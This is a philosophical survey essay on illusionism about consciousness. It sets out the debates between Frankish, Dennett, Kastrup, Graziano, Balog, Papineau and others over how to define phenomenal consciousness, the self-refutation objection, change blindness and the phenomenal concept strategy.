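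A woman might say that her coffee has a certain feel, without claiming that the feel is private or indescribable. She can recognise the taste, compare it with others, enjoy it and struggle to describe it. Frankish would ask what else she means. If she says that only she can know the feel, she is describing classic qualia. If she can't add anything, zero qualia are enough. Frankish thinks the notion of diet qualia misleads philosophers because it suggests that physicalists and dualists agree about what needs explaining. He thinks they should argue about whether there are any classic qualia to explain.

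The woman might reply that she can't say more because the notion is basic. Schwitzgebel holds that phenomenal consciousness is a foundationally simple concept, and people can't say much about pink either without using other colour words. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, is suspicious of terms like "phenomenal consciousness" because philosophers define them by one another. But a circle of definitions is harmless if people can learn one of the words from examples, as they learn "pink", and Frankish has conceded that Schwitzgebel's examples pick something out.

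Frankish also uses an argument of Dennett's that doesn't rely on the four features. When part of a picture keeps changing colour and a brief blank hides each change, viewers often fail to notice. Suppose a realist is one of these viewers. If she says that her colour experience was changing before she noticed, then she is no authority on her own experience, which may be changing all the time. If she says that it changed only when she noticed, her experience seems to be constructed from her judgements, as illusionists hold. If she says that she doesn't know, it is hard to see what could settle the matter. A modest realist can give the first answer without giving up much. She never claimed to be infallible, and missing changes that an experimenter has deliberately hidden doesn't show that she misses them in ordinary life.

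Frankish sums up his position by challenging realists to provide a notion of phenomenality that is "substantive" enough that illusionists would have to reject it, but that carries no commitment a physicalist must reject. He denies that Schwitzgebel's notion is substantive. Schwitzgebel replied in 2020 that he still didn't see why.

The answer depends on what Frankish requires of a substantive notion of phenomenality. He explains the notion through what he calls the phenomenality language game, in which people acquire the concept by attending to how coffee smells, asking where the colour of an after-image is, imagining zombies, and hearing from scientists that colours are really "in" us. They also learn theoretical claims, such as that phenomenal properties are ineffable, intrinsic and radically private. If a notion must include those claims to be substantive, reductive realists can't meet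 the challenge, but we learn nothing about consciousness from their failure.

Frankish's challenge is fairer if "substantive" just means having more content than the zero notion, in which case Schwitzgebel's notion seems to qualify. His definition doesn't settle whether an unattended ache is conscious, whereas the zero notion ties consciousness to a disposition to judge. Two notions can differ in content and still apply to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. So a reductive realist can say her notion has its own content and may turn out to apply to a brain state. But she can't use it to refute illusionism, because the feature Schwitzgebel's examples share may turn out to be the one Frankish describes.

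### Is the disagreement only about a word?

Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, asks how some philosophers can doubt that phenomenal consciousness exists when others think nobody could reasonably doubt it. The paper considers six characterisations of phenomenal consciousness. On the basic one, a state is phenomenally conscious if being in it involves feeling some way. A headache qualifies, but losing a hair in the ordinary way does not. Niikawa argues that even illusionists accept that people feel something in this everyday sense. The other five characterisations each add a condition to the basic one. One of them has two versions, and most come from Frankish's language game.

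| What the characterisation adds | Can one reasonably doubt that anything fits? |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond feeling some way | No |
| The feeling is what a person attends to when she names it to herself | No |
| The feeling differs from all her physical and functional properties | Yes |
| The feeling only *seems* to differ from them | No |
| The feeling includes colours, tastes and smells as she experiences them | No |
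| The feeling is ineffable, intrinsic or radically private | Yes |
| If she seems to feel something, she does feel something | Disputed, but only because people disagree about adding one of the doubtful conditions |

Niikawa concludes that the disagreement is about terminology. Illusionists use "phenomenal consciousness" in a sense that leaves its existence open to doubt, and the philosophers who find them ridiculous use it in a sense that doesn't. Few realists would define consciousness as ineffable or radically private, so the remaining question is whether to define it as non-physical. An eliminativist who defines it that way makes the incompatibility premise true by definition. Niikawa doesn't think the dispute is trivial for that reason. Philosophers introduced the term "phenomenal consciousness" along with thought experiments about zombies, and an illusionist may say that the word "phenomenal"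 is unnecessary unless the term means something non-physical.

Niikawa's diagnosis explains why critics call illusionists crazy and illusionists feel misunderstood, but it covers only part of the debate. A dualist and an illusionist can agree to define consciousness as non-physical and still disagree about whether it exists, and Niikawa allows that this would be a substantive dispute. Niikawa also treats the conflict with physicalism as illusionists' main reason for doubt, but Dennett's coffee tasters and Lara's surgery are meant to raise doubts that don't depend on physicalism. If either argument had worked against a modest notion of felt quality, it would have given a reason to doubt consciousness without defining it as non-physical.

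### Loaded without saying so

Prinz argues that people learn phenomenal terms by pointing to examples rather than by description. If the examples have physical correlates, the words refer to those correlates, and realism is true. Frankish replies that a person may learn a word from examples and still associate a description with it, perhaps one acquired later. If that description is radically wrong, it is misleading to keep using the word.

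Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, describes a dilemma for illusionists. If they define consciousness in a loaded way, it becomes easy to deny, but they risk attacking something realists don't believe in. If they define it innocently, the denial looks unattractive. Kammerer recommends the innocent definition because he thinks the concept realists have in mind is "explicitly innocent but implicitly loaded".

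A definition by example can pick out real people and still rest on a false belief about them. Suppose villagers agree that Agnes, Marion and Joan are witches and that the miller and the priest are not, and they define a witch as anyone with the feature that the three women obviously share. The definition doesn't mention magic. The women do have things in common, since all three are old and poor and live alone, and the villagers agree about which newcomers are witches. But if the feature that seems so obvious to the villagers is the power to curse, the village has no witches, only women whom the villagers are disposed to judge to be witches. Schwitzgebel allows for this possibility when he assumes that the folk category isn't empty or broken, but his definition can't show that the assumption is true.

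Illusionists therefore have the stronger case when they deny that an innocent definition guarantees that consciousness exists. But it doesn't follow that the concept of consciousness is like the villagers' concept of a witch. Many people find it almost impossible to see how a pain could be a brain state, and illusionists may take this as a sign that the concept excludes it. But sixteenth-century people found it just as hard to see how the Earth could be moving, and motionlessness turned out not to be part of what they meant by "the Earth". Illusionists need evidence that people who talk about pain are committed to its being non-physical, and don't merely find it hard to believe that it's physical. Philosophers can't get this evidence by consulting one another's definitions, and some have run experiments on what other people think.

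Shabasson tries not to rely on a single definition of consciousness. He examines four pictures of phenomenal consciousness that realists hold and argues that each is conceptually incoherent. If he is right, a realist can't defend her view by switching from one picture to another, and his argument needs no premise about what physical things could be. But the four pictures must cover everything a realist could mean, and a realist who defines consciousness by example may decline to offer a picture.

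Kammerer also warns illusionists against redefining "phenomenal consciousness" so that they can call themselves realists. He would rather they say openly that it doesn't exist. This is good advice if the concept is loaded. If it isn't, an illusionist who says that pains are real and are brain states hasn't redefined anything and is a reductive realist.

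## Can experience be an illusion without an inner observer?

Illusionists say that phenomenal consciousness, however they define it, only seems to exist, and many readers think the word "seems" defeats the theory. A mirage is an illusion because a traveller has an experience that presents water where there is only sand. If experience is an illusion, it must appear to somebody, and that appearance seems to be another experience. Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, lists the questions he has learned to expect: "Whose illusion? And would it not be a conscious illusion?"

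### An illusion of pain

In an essay for The New York Review of Books, Strawson gives the example of a person hypnotized into feeling intense pain. Someone might call the pain illusory because the person's body is unharmed, but Strawson answers that "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain". He thinks that pain, unlike a mirage, has no gap between how it seems and how it is. By the same reasoning, anyone who has the illusion of experience has an experience.

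The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup used a similar argument against the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who holds that the brain builds a simplified model of itself and that people who rely on it describe their consciousness as "a ghostly, non-physical essence". In *The desperate art of obfuscation*, Kastrup (2019) objects that illusions are experiences too, so the theory presupposes what it should explain. He adds that a self-model would explain only metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own mind. He doubts that his cats think about having an ethereal self, but he believes a cat feels something unpleasant if he steps on its tail.

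Frankish replied that objections of this kind assume that seeming to notice a mental quality means being aware of that very quality. Kastrup answers in *No ghost, just a shell* that his own argument assumes only that the illusion seems like something, even if it matches no real quality, because "the very seeming is already a quality".

Strawson and Kastrup both rely on a view of what seeming is. Strawson clearly takes seeming to feel pain to mean feeling something painful. On that reading, his sentence means that a person who feels pain feels pain, which is true but gives an illusionist no new reason to think the feeling is phenomenal. If seeming to feel pain instead means believing that one feels it, then the belief is enough to produce the pain, and a realist should hesitate to defend a property that exists because somebody believes in it. The philosopher Amber Ross, whose argument Frankish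 reports, counts any view on which people's beliefs help determine the facts about their experience as a kind of illusionism.

Dennett replied, also in The New York Review of Books, that Strawson had misidentified the illusion. People who reflect on consciousness come to think they are directly acquainted with certain fundamental properties, and Dennett calls this "a philosopher's illusion". A person can believe she has infallible access to her mind without having it, so the illusion does not require the access it is about. This reply works against a theory of experience. The hypnotised person may have no such theory, but his leg hurts, and Dennett still has to say what that consists in.

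### The Cartesian theatre and the extra conversions

Dennett thinks people find the objection irresistible because they picture consciousness as a show in a Cartesian theatre, watched by an inner observer. On that picture, an illusion would be a misleading show, which would still need someone to watch it. His main argument against the theatre is about how the brain would have to produce such a show.

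Cells in the retina convert light into trains of electrical spikes. Hair cells in the ear do the same with pressure waves, and receptors in the nose with molecules in the air. Scientists understand this first conversion well. Because the spikes are much alike whichever sense they come from, one might suppose that the brain later turns them back into something colourful or noisy, as a television turns a signal back into a picture. That would be a second conversion, from spikes into qualia.

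But a person who sees red can also say so, and nerves control the muscles she speaks with. If the red she talks about is a quale, something must turn it back into spikes before it can affect what she says, so the theatre needs a third conversion. Frankish asks how a brain could carry it out. Neuroscientists can't build a detector for non-physical qualities, and it is hard to see how evolution could have done so. Even if it had, a physical detector would sometimes go wrong, and people would lose the certainty about their own qualia that the theatre was supposed to explain. The detour also looks pointless, like recording a video by filming the screen it plays on instead of plugging the recorder into the source.

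Dennett thinks brains could have worked as an inner theatre, but that they actually do everything with spikes. To loosen the intuition that spikes can't do this, he imagines showing films to Stone Age hunters. They see coloured pictures on a strip of celluloid and understand roughly how the projector works. Then they watch a DVD, find no pictures on the disc, and suspect magic. They haven't realised that a pattern of differences can stand for colour without being coloured. Dennett thinks people who insist on colours in the mind are making the same mistake.

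The hunters still see colours on the screen when the DVD plays, so a critic may say that the story only postpones the problem. Dennett answers that playback is optional. He describes a military drone with a safety device that checks each video frame for red crosses, so that the drone won't fire on ambulances. The device works directly on the digital signal, so installing a screen inside the drone wouldn't improve it.

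The argument is strong against anyone who thinks that qualia are a further product of the brain's activity and also that they affect what people do. A dualist can avoid the third conversion by saying that qualia have no effects, but then her qualia play no part in causing her to say that she has them. A reductive realist can avoid it more easily, because if a quale is some of the spike activity, nothing has to be converted into a second medium. Tye (2018) takes this route in *The Grand Illusion*, a review of a later book by Dennett. He accepts that there is no inner theatre and no red stripe in the head of someone who seems to see one. But he still asks, if consciousness is an illusion, "To whom, or what, would it be appearing?" So a philosopher can raise the self-refutation objection without believing in the theatre, and illusionists can't answer it just by showing that there is no theatre.

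### "No real seemings"

Dennett holds that seeming is a kind of judging. When an object seems pink to someone, she judges that it is pink, and there is no further event of its *really* seeming pink. He gives the example of an afterimage. A person who stares at an American flag in complementary colours and then looks at a blank surface will seem to see a flag with red stripes, though there is no red stripe on the surface, on her retina or in her brain. People feel that a red stripe must exist somewhere to cause this, but Dennett argues that the cause of a seeming need not resemble what seems to be there. For instance, Scrooge tells Marley's ghost that it may be an undigested bit of beef, and he could be right even if nothing ghost-shaped came between the beef and his belief in the ghost.

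An obvious difficulty is that people often disbelieve appearances. As McGinn points out, someone who knows she has been hallucinating may reject what seems to be in front of her, so seeming can't be believing. Dennett can reply that he uses "judgment" very broadly, for small discriminations throughout the brain and even for those the drone makes, and that a person's considered opinion can conflict with many of these.

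The drone detects a red cross, but few people would say that anything seems red to it, so Dennett needs a further ingredient. He finds one in expectation, starting from David Hume's account of causation. After seeing many balls break windows, a person expects the window to break when she sees a ball fly towards it, and she mistakes this inner expectation for a link that she can see between the two events. Dennett extends this to the cuteness of babies. A person who looks into a crib feels an urge to cuddle and protect the baby. She also expects to have that urge, and when the urge comes, she takes it as confirmation that the baby has a property, cuteness, that caused it. Dennett compares systems without such expectations to a bank of elevators. Elevators respond to many situations, but they don't anticipate their own responses, so nothing is manifest to them.

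On Dennett's account, the illusion need not have a single inner recipient. He thinks other people's need to know what is going on in a person's mind has shaped her ability to tell them, and with it her sense of her own experience. The neuroscientists Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga consider patients who have had the main connection between the two halves of the brain surgically cut. Each half shows signs of being conscious. Marinsek and Gazzaniga tentatively conclude that if consciousness is an introspective illusion, each half has its own illusion.

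### Frankish's pattern of reactions

Frankish starts from Dennett's idea that consciousness is like fame. Most of the information that reaches the senses has little effect, but some of it sets off reactions across the brain and body, changing what a person believes, remembers, wants and says, and perhaps her heartbeat and breathing. Frankish holds that the experience is the sum of these reactions, not something extra that arises from them.

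His example is an afterimage. Someone stares at a patch of purplish blue for a minute and then looks at a white wall, which at first looks yellow. Her retina has adapted to the blue light and become relatively more sensitive to its opposite, so the white wall triggers the reactions that a yellow surface normally would, including the inclination to think "yellow" and whatever memories and moods yellow evokes. If she knows about afterimages, she won't believe that the wall is yellow, but the reactions are automatic, so they continue. When she says that the wall *seems* yellow, she is reporting these reactions, which don't require the wall or anything inside her to be yellow.

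People usually accept such reports without question, and Frankish explains why by imagining a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting, "The fire alarm is going off!" The recording can't be false when the alarm plays it, because playing it is how the alarm goes off. Similarly, yellow things dispose people to say that they are yellow, or at least seem so, and this disposition is one of the reactions yellow things cause. A woman who sincerely says that the dress seems yellow is therefore showing part of the reaction she reports, so she can be right without certain knowledge of an inner object.

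The alarm comparison supports less than it may appear to. If the alarm also had bells and flashing lights, and a fault made it play only the recording, it would be unclear whether the alarm was going off. Similarly, a confused person might say that the dress seems yellow without having the rest of the yellow reaction. Frankish allows for something like this, since he says that the mechanisms people use to monitor their reactions can malfunction. On his account, people are usually right about how things seem to them, but not because of any special faculty.

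Frankish's answer to the self-refutation objection follows from this. If an ordinary illusion is a pattern of reactions, so is the illusion of qualia, and that pattern includes the firm belief that one is acquainted with simple inner qualities. People have this belief because their brains track their own reactions only in outline. A person needs to recognise her reaction to yellow and compare it with her reaction to orange, but she doesn't need the details, so the reaction strikes her as simple and impossible to describe. Frankish suggests that a reader imagine all the effects an inner show would have on her and then leave out the show.

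Frankish could even accept Strawson's sentence about the hypnotised person. If the hypnotist has produced the whole pattern of reactions that makes up a pain, then on Frankish's view the person is in pain, and there is no gap between seeming to be in pain and being in pain. Frankish and Strawson would still disagree about what a pain is, but the hypnosis example doesn't help to decide between their views.

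### What people miss in their own experience

Frankish also argues that people are often wrong about their experience, which would be surprising if they were directly acquainted with it. His main evidence is change blindness. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated a scene with an altered version of it, separated by brief blank fields. An object appeared and disappeared, changed colour or moved. Observers had up to a minute to respond, but they found it extremely difficult to identify the change, even when it was large and kept recurring. They were much faster when a word gave them a cue, so the changes were not simply too faint to see.

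Suppose a car in a picture turns from red to green and a viewer doesn't notice. Frankish takes a dilemma from Dennett about such cases. Either the viewer's qualia turned green without her knowing it, or they changed only when she noticed, although qualia were supposed to be what enables people to notice colours. Frankish thinks the same puzzle arises in everyday life. A man looks for the pickles in the fridge, doesn't see them, then looks again and finds the jar on the middle shelf. It is hard to say what his experience of that spot was like the first time.

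The realist's best reply is that to notice a change, the viewer must not only see the colours before and after it but also hold the earlier one in mind and compare it with the present one. The viewer may have experienced red and then green and failed only to compare them. Similarly, nobody sees the hour hand of a clock move, but anyone can see where it is at noon and again at three. Rensink (2000) distinguishes failing to see a change from failing to see an unattended object. The pickle jar is an unattended object, so the realist needs another answer for it. She can say that the man experienced a greenish shape but didn't recognise it as the jar. Kastrup says more generally that people have experiences without being aware of having them, as they do with their own breathing.

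A realist who replies that the viewer's experience of the colour changed unnoticed separates having an experience from knowing what it is like, as Shabasson does. She then can't argue that an experience must exist because people always know what they are experiencing. But change blindness doesn't refute Strawson's claim about pain. He claimed that what seems to be there is there, and the unnoticed change is an experience that is there without seeming to the viewer to be.

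Evidence about colour at the edge of vision comes closer to refuting him. Most people think they see a scene in full colour right to the edges of their vision. Frankish suggests that they fix their gaze on one point while a friend holds up objects to the side. They will struggle to identify the objects or name their colours. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* describes a study by Cohen and colleagues (2020) in which people wearing virtual-reality headsets explored moving, realistic scenes. The equipment tracked their gaze and kept colour only around the point they were looking at, while the rest of the scene faded to grey. People often failed to notice, some even when less than 5 per cent of the display was in colour.

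If their experience lost its colour along with the display, these people were wrong about how things seemed to them. But their brains may have supplied the missing colour from memory and expectation, in which case their experience was as colourful as they thought and they were wrong only about the display. The review treats how far the brain reconstructs the edge of vision in this way as an open question. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* notes that the eye has fewer colour-sensitive cells there, but that people can perceive some colour surprisingly far out if the objects are large enough. So the study shows that people are poor judges of what is in front of them at the edge of vision, but not yet that they are wrong about their experience. Illusionists can fairly ask what would reveal whether the missing colour was "in experience", and realists don't have a good answer.

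### Why the illusion seems impossible

Even people who accept that introspection is unreliable usually find illusionism hard to make sense of. They can imagine being wrong about almost anything except whether they are having an experience. Kammerer thinks illusionists need to explain this. According to his explanation, as Frankish summarises it, people are born with a rough theory of perception that shapes how they think about their own minds. In this theory, the world appears to a person through her experiences. She is under an illusion when a thing isn't there but she is in the same mental state as someone who really perceives it.

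The theory works well for a mirage, because even when there is no water, the traveller can be in the same state as someone who sees water. But it produces a contradiction when applied to a toothache. To be under the illusion of a toothache, a person would have to be in the same mental state as someone who is correctly aware of having one. That state includes the toothache, so she would both have it and not have it. Kammerer concludes that illusionism seems absurd because people can only think of illusions in this way. He proposes that illusionists instead use a technical notion, on which an illusion is an inaccurate representation that arises regularly in certain conditions and persists whatever the person believes.

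Strawson's argument about hypnosis follows this pattern closely, which supports Kammerer's account. But an inborn belief can be true, and if people's rough theory of perception is correct about pains, illusionism is as incoherent as it seems. Kammerer's account therefore doesn't show that the illusion is possible. It does weaken one argument against illusionism, because if people would find the view absurd whether or not it was true, their finding it absurd is poor evidence that it is false. A realist may reply that she isn't relying on any theory, because she is directly acquainted with her toothache. Frankish suggests that the idea of acquaintance may itself come from the inborn theory, but neither he nor Kammerer has established this.

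If introspection misrepresents a brain state as a throbbing feel, a critic will say that there is something it is like to be under this illusion, so the feel has returned one level up. Karak (2024), in *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?*, similarly objects that phenomenal illusions seem to be phenomenal. Frankish initially answered that they don't. The philosopher Derk Pereboom thinks that they do, and that this is a second illusion, in which introspection also misrepresents its own representation of the brain state as having a feel. The critic will want a third illusion to account for the second, and so on without end. But a further level arises only if the person also represents the second one to herself, and Pereboom sees no reason to think that she does.

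Frankish agrees that the series stops, because there is a limit to how far people can introspect on their own introspecting. He is puzzled, though, that a representation of an experience should feel like the experience, since a description of a smell doesn't smell. He prefers Kammerer's idea that when people try to imagine an illusion of pain, their inborn theory makes them include the pain.

Both versions avoid an infinite regress, but neither answers Kastrup's objection. If even one illusion has to feel like something, limiting the number of illusions to two doesn't remove the problem.

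### Graziano's attention schema

Graziano has a more specific proposal about what people introspect. A person can attend to a conversation behind her without turning her head. Her brain processes those voices more deeply than the others, and it needs to keep track of this processing to control it. Graziano thinks it does so with a simple model, which he calls the attention schema. The model leaves out neurons and signals, and represents attention as a kind of private grasp that a self has on things.

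When a person with such a model looks at an apple and introspects, she finds its colour, its shape and what seems to be an immaterial grasp of them. Graziano imagines a robot with the same model. The robot describes its "mental possession" of the apple as an essence inside itself. The theory is meant to explain why people are so sure that they are conscious.

Graziano dislikes the term "illusionism" because attention is real and the brain's model of it works well. He calls consciousness "a useful caricature of something real and mechanistic". Frankish accepts the point and distinguishes two things that illusionists call illusions. One is the sketchy representation, which is no more a mistake than the icons on a computer desktop. The other is the mistaken judgement, based on this representation, that people have an inner world of simple qualities.

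Kastrup complains in *The Mysterious Reappearance of Consciousness* (IAI News) that Graziano changes what he means by "consciousness". Graziano has written that consciousness "doesn't happen", yet he denies having said that it doesn't exist. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to Graziano's argument in *Why you don't know your own mind*. He argues that the brain's models are always simplifications, so the chair a person thinks she sees differs from the real chair, and the consciousness she thinks she has differs from the one she has. But nobody concludes from this that there are no chairs. At most the argument supports weak illusionism, the view that felt qualities exist but people misdescribe them.

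Kastrup's point about his cats is less persuasive. A cat that can keep its attention on a mouse may have a model of its attention without ever pondering its nature. His other main objection is that experience can't be an adaptation, because every function of the brain could go on "in the dark". He presents this as a consequence of physicalism, but it follows only if experience is something beyond the brain's functions, which Graziano denies. Here Kastrup, the critic of illusionism, is the one assuming that feeling and function are separate.

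### Explained or renamed?

Kastrup thinks that illusionists have only changed the subject. He says he could just as well announce that consciousness is the microscopic twitching of his left big toe. The comparison is unfair to Frankish. Unlike the toe theory, his account explains why a dress seems one colour in the shop and another outside, why a white wall can seem yellow to someone who knows that it isn't, and why people can recognise a shade that they can't describe. So Frankish does explain seeming, in the everyday sense in which a shopper says that a dress seems yellow.

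Critics will say that the shopper's remark has a further sense, in which the yellow is vividly present to her. In *Dennett on seeming*, Carman (2007) objects that Dennett's reduction of sensory seeming to judgement is implausible, and calls the denial of any difference between them "neo-Cartesian". The label is partly fair, since Descartes also counted sensations as a kind of thought. Frankish's version is less vulnerable to this objection because the reactions he appeals to include emotions, bodily changes and associations as well as judgements. He can therefore explain what a vivid yellow involves beyond a bare opinion about yellow.

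Nicholas Humphrey, a British psychologist who once proposed an illusionist theory, now thinks it absurd that anyone could experience a feel that doesn't exist. He holds that once a sensation represents a person as feeling a certain way, the feel exists. Frankish replies that Humphrey may only mean that sensations represent something real, the way the person is responding, and an illusionist can agree with that. If Humphrey means that representing the feel creates a new property, he has become a realist. Tye is equally hard to classify. He says that seeming to see a red stripe is a state that represents the world and becomes conscious through its role in a central workspace, which makes it available to many parts of the brain. This is close to Frankish's neural fame, but Tye offers it as a way of keeping experience.

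The self-refutation objection therefore doesn't prove that illusionism is incoherent, because it works only if seeming is itself phenomenal, and illusionists deny that. But to support their denial they need an account of seeming that covers pains and colours, and they don't have one. Frankish concedes that illusionists can so far offer only "vague sketches" of how the illusion arises, and that some aspects of colour experience seem deeply resistant to such explanation. He asks critics to let the research go ahead before they trust their intuition. A fuller theory would have to explain, from a person's reactions alone, why yellow seems to her the way it does and not the way orange does, and why a burn seems so much worse than either.

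## Can a materialist keep qualia and avoid dualism?

Illusionists struggle to explain why yellow seems one way to a person and orange another. Reductive realists have a simpler answer. They think yellow seems as it does because the person is in a brain state with a particular feel, and that this feel is itself a physical or functional property of the state. Since they hold that felt qualities exist and that everything is physical, they have to reject the premise that these claims are incompatible and explain why it looks true to so many people.

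In *Illusionism's discontent*, the philosopher Katalin Balog says Frankish presents illusionism as the least bad of three flawed positions, the other two being reductive realism and a group that includes dualism. She would rank illusionism last. Reductive realists also accuse illusionists of thinking like dualists for accepting the dualist's main argument, and illusionists accuse reductive realists of the same for keeping the dualist's qualia.

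### One argument, two conclusions

Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, supports the first complaint with a simple version of Chalmers's zombie argument. P is a complete physical description of the world, and Q is some truth about experience, such as that a woman looking at a tomato is experiencing red.

1. One can conceive of P being true and Q false.
2. If one can conceive of this, it is possible.
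3. If Q is true, and P could have been true without it, then physicalism is false.

The dualist and the illusionist agree on the argument until its last step, where the dualist concludes from Q that physicalism is false and the illusionist concludes from physicalism that Q is false. Balog rejects the second premise, which moves from what people can conceive to what is possible. Descartes had relied on God to justify that move.

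This reply answers an illusionist who uses the zombie argument, but Frankish doesn't need that argument. His argument from simplicity assumes only that felt qualities look anomalous, and from this he infers that they are probably illusory. To answer him, a reductive realist has to explain why an ordinary physical property would look anomalous to the person who has it.

### How scientists find out that two things are one

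Jesse Prinz defends reductive realism in *Against Illusionism* (2016). As Frankish reports, Prinz thinks that illusionists, like dualists, expect too much of a physicalist theory. Both want to deduce felt qualities from facts about the brain. When they can't, dualists conclude that the qualities are non-physical, and illusionists conclude that they don't exist. Prinz replies that people infer identities from correlations and partial explanations rather than deducing them, and that a theory deserves to be accepted if it explains enough features of consciousness.

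Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, draws support from the history of chemistry. Nineteenth-century chemists did not work out from basic physics that sodium chloride must be white, form crystals and dissolve in water, since the physics they needed was more than a century away. They concluded that salt is sodium chloride because they found sodium chloride wherever there was salt, and the two had some of the same causes and effects. Doctors identified consumption with tuberculosis infection in much the same way, and nobody complained that either identification left an explanatory gap.

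Papineau, a British philosopher, thinks the same reasoning could show that pains are the firing of certain neurons in the prefrontal cortex. If those neurons fire when and only when someone is in pain, and if the identity would explain why trapped nerves cause pain and aspirin blocks it, then we should accept the identity, as the chemists did with salt.

His reason for looking for such identities is causal. Descartes thought that minds move bodies, and from Newton's day into the twentieth century physicists were open to mental forces, as well as chemical, magnetic and vital ones. Most scientists gave up the idea of separate mental forces only in the middle of the twentieth century, once they understood in detail how neurons work electrically and chemically. If physical causes fully account for a man's snatching his hand from a stove, then his pain can have helped to move the hand only if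 it is one of those causes. A philosopher who reasons like this bases her materialism on recent physiology, not on Descartes. But the physiology is not evidence for her view over eliminativism, because an eliminativist can accept all of it and deny that the state that moves the hand has a felt quality.

Frankish accepts that scientists may first infer an identity from partial explanations, but he expects them to make sense of it later, just as chemists can now explain why sodium chloride dissolves. He doesn't see why consciousness should be an exception, especially when the feature that is hard to explain is the central one. He calls an approach that leaves out phenomenality itself "too partial".

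Frankish is right that explanation usually follows. But chemists came to explain how salt behaves, not why sodium chloride *is* salt, and nobody expected them to explain that. Neuroscientists may similarly explain why a burn hurts for longer than a pinprick and why distraction dulls the pain. If someone then asks why the neural activity comes with the pain, a reductive realist can reply that the question assumes two things where there is one. This reply is fair only if she already has good evidence for the identity. Otherwise anyone could protect any identity claim, however implausible, by refusing to explain it.

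Prinz also explains why people feel a gap. He thinks they know their experiences by acquaintance, which means having them without representing them, and that science can't provide this sort of knowledge. Because a conscious state is accessible to the rest of the mind, he thinks a person can learn from it about the state itself as well as about the world. For example, people see sharp boundaries between colours because of how their minds sort light. Frankish doubts that seeing these boundaries tells them anything about the state itself. A woman who sees bands in a rainbow gets information, right or wrong, about the rainbow. He adds that a brain state influences thought through what it represents, so a feature that the brain doesn't represent could make no difference to what anyone thinks. If he is right, acquaintance can't be what leads people to believe that they have qualia.

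### Two concepts of one property

Many reductive realists explain the gap by the way people think about experience. Balog traces this approach, known as the phenomenal concept strategy, to a 1990 article by Brian Loar. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Dualists say she has learned a fact that her physical knowledge left out. According to the phenomenal concept strategy, she has acquired a new way of thinking about something she already knew.

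1. Before she sees red, Mary knows from her textbooks that a certain brain state occurs in people who look at tomatoes. Call it B.
2. When she looks at a tomato, she goes into state B herself. She attends to it and forms a concept that she might express as "this feel".
3. "This feel" and "B" are two concepts of one property.
4. Her concept of B describes neurons and what they do. Her concept "this feel" doesn't describe anything, because she uses the experience itself as a sample.
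5. So she can't get from one concept to the other by reasoning alone, and she can conceive of B without the feel.

The gap is between two of Mary's concepts and would exist even if materialism were true, so it isn't evidence against materialism. This gives reductive realists the answer they needed to Frankish's argument from simplicity.

Balog explains the fourth step by saying that a phenomenal concept partly consists of the experience it stands for. Someone thinking about her own excitement uses her present excitement to think about it. Similarly, the sentence *The raven said "nevermore"* contains the word it is about. Balog argues that illusionism requires that a person's awareness of an experience could occur without the experience, and that phenomenal concepts rule this out.

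She also asks how people could have phenomenal concepts if there were no felt qualities. People can form the concept of a unicorn by combining the concepts of a horse and a horn, but phenomenal concepts seem too simple to be built from others. Frankish suspects that they only seem simple. Patients with pain asymbolia recognise their pains but no longer find them distressing, which suggests that the ordinary concept of pain includes an emotional part that theirs may lack. He admits that explaining the content of phenomenal concepts is a major challenge for illusionists.

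### Does the gap lie in the concepts?

Frankish makes two objections to the strategy. First, a concept may contain something without standing for it, just as the word "cat" contains the letter *c* but isn't about it. Second, the strategy explains at most why people think experiences could be non-physical, not how they could be physical. He imagines an equally direct concept of a state with no feel, such as a belief. A woman might pick out her belief that it is Tuesday by attending to it, and she couldn't learn from any textbook which neurons she had picked out. Yet she might easily accept that the belief was physical. So the directness of a concept doesn't explain why people are so baffled by pain.

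Papineau is a physicalist who accepts phenomenal concepts, but he doesn't think their directness explains the explanatory gap. Names are direct too, and nobody could deduce from physics that Cary Grant was Archie Leach, the name he was born with. Yet people who learn this don't ask why Archie Leach gives rise to Cary Grant. Papineau thinks the gap arises because everyone, including himself, finds it almost impossible to believe that feelings are brain states. People slip into thinking of a pain and its neurons as two things that go together, and then ask why they do. On this account, the gap is a symptom of an intuition in favour of dualism, and it would disappear if people could fully believe the identity.

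Papineau, like Frankish, thinks that people are prone to a false dualist belief about their own minds. Papineau thinks the mistake is to believe that the feeling is distinct from the brain state, while Frankish thinks it is to believe that such a feeling exists at all. Both need to explain why the belief is so hard to give up.

Tartaglia thinks the error is in the phenomenal concept itself, so a materialist can't keep the concept and drop the error. He objects that followers of Loar treat phenomenal concepts as empty pointers, which pick out brain states without presenting them as being like anything. He argues that if people's concepts were empty, nobody would have been puzzled about consciousness. He concludes that Loar's followers are asking people to adopt a new concept while claiming to defend the old one. He prefers Smart and Place, who saw that materialists would have to give up part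 of how people think about experience.

This is a good objection to the empty version of the strategy. It is less effective against Balog, who thinks that a phenomenal concept gives a person a substantial grasp of the experience because the concept contains it. Papineau can also explain the puzzlement without treating the concept as mistaken. A person may have an accurate idea of how her toothache feels yet be unable to believe that a toothache is physical, so Tartaglia needs to show that the disbelief is part of her idea of the toothache.

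Frankish illustrates his view with the Gregundrum, a real three-dimensional object that looks from one angle like a Penrose triangle, a figure that couldn't exist in space. Someone who learns to spot Gregundra by that look is tracking something real, although the look misrepresents it badly. Frankish thinks that phenomenal concepts may likewise track physical properties while misrepresenting them. A reductive realist can accept that these concepts track physical properties but question whether they misrepresent them. A Gregundrum isn't the impossible triangle it appears to be, but a toothache that feels sharp, throbbing and on the left could be a brain state with all of those features, if "sharp" and "throbbing" describe how it feels.

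Balog is more vulnerable to another of Frankish's replies. She holds that an experience has its character, which she calls "very substantial, very spectacular", whether or not the person is thinking about it. Frankish answers that if people grasp this character just by having the experience, their concepts can't be the source of the puzzle, because they could ask how the brain produces the character before forming any concept of it.

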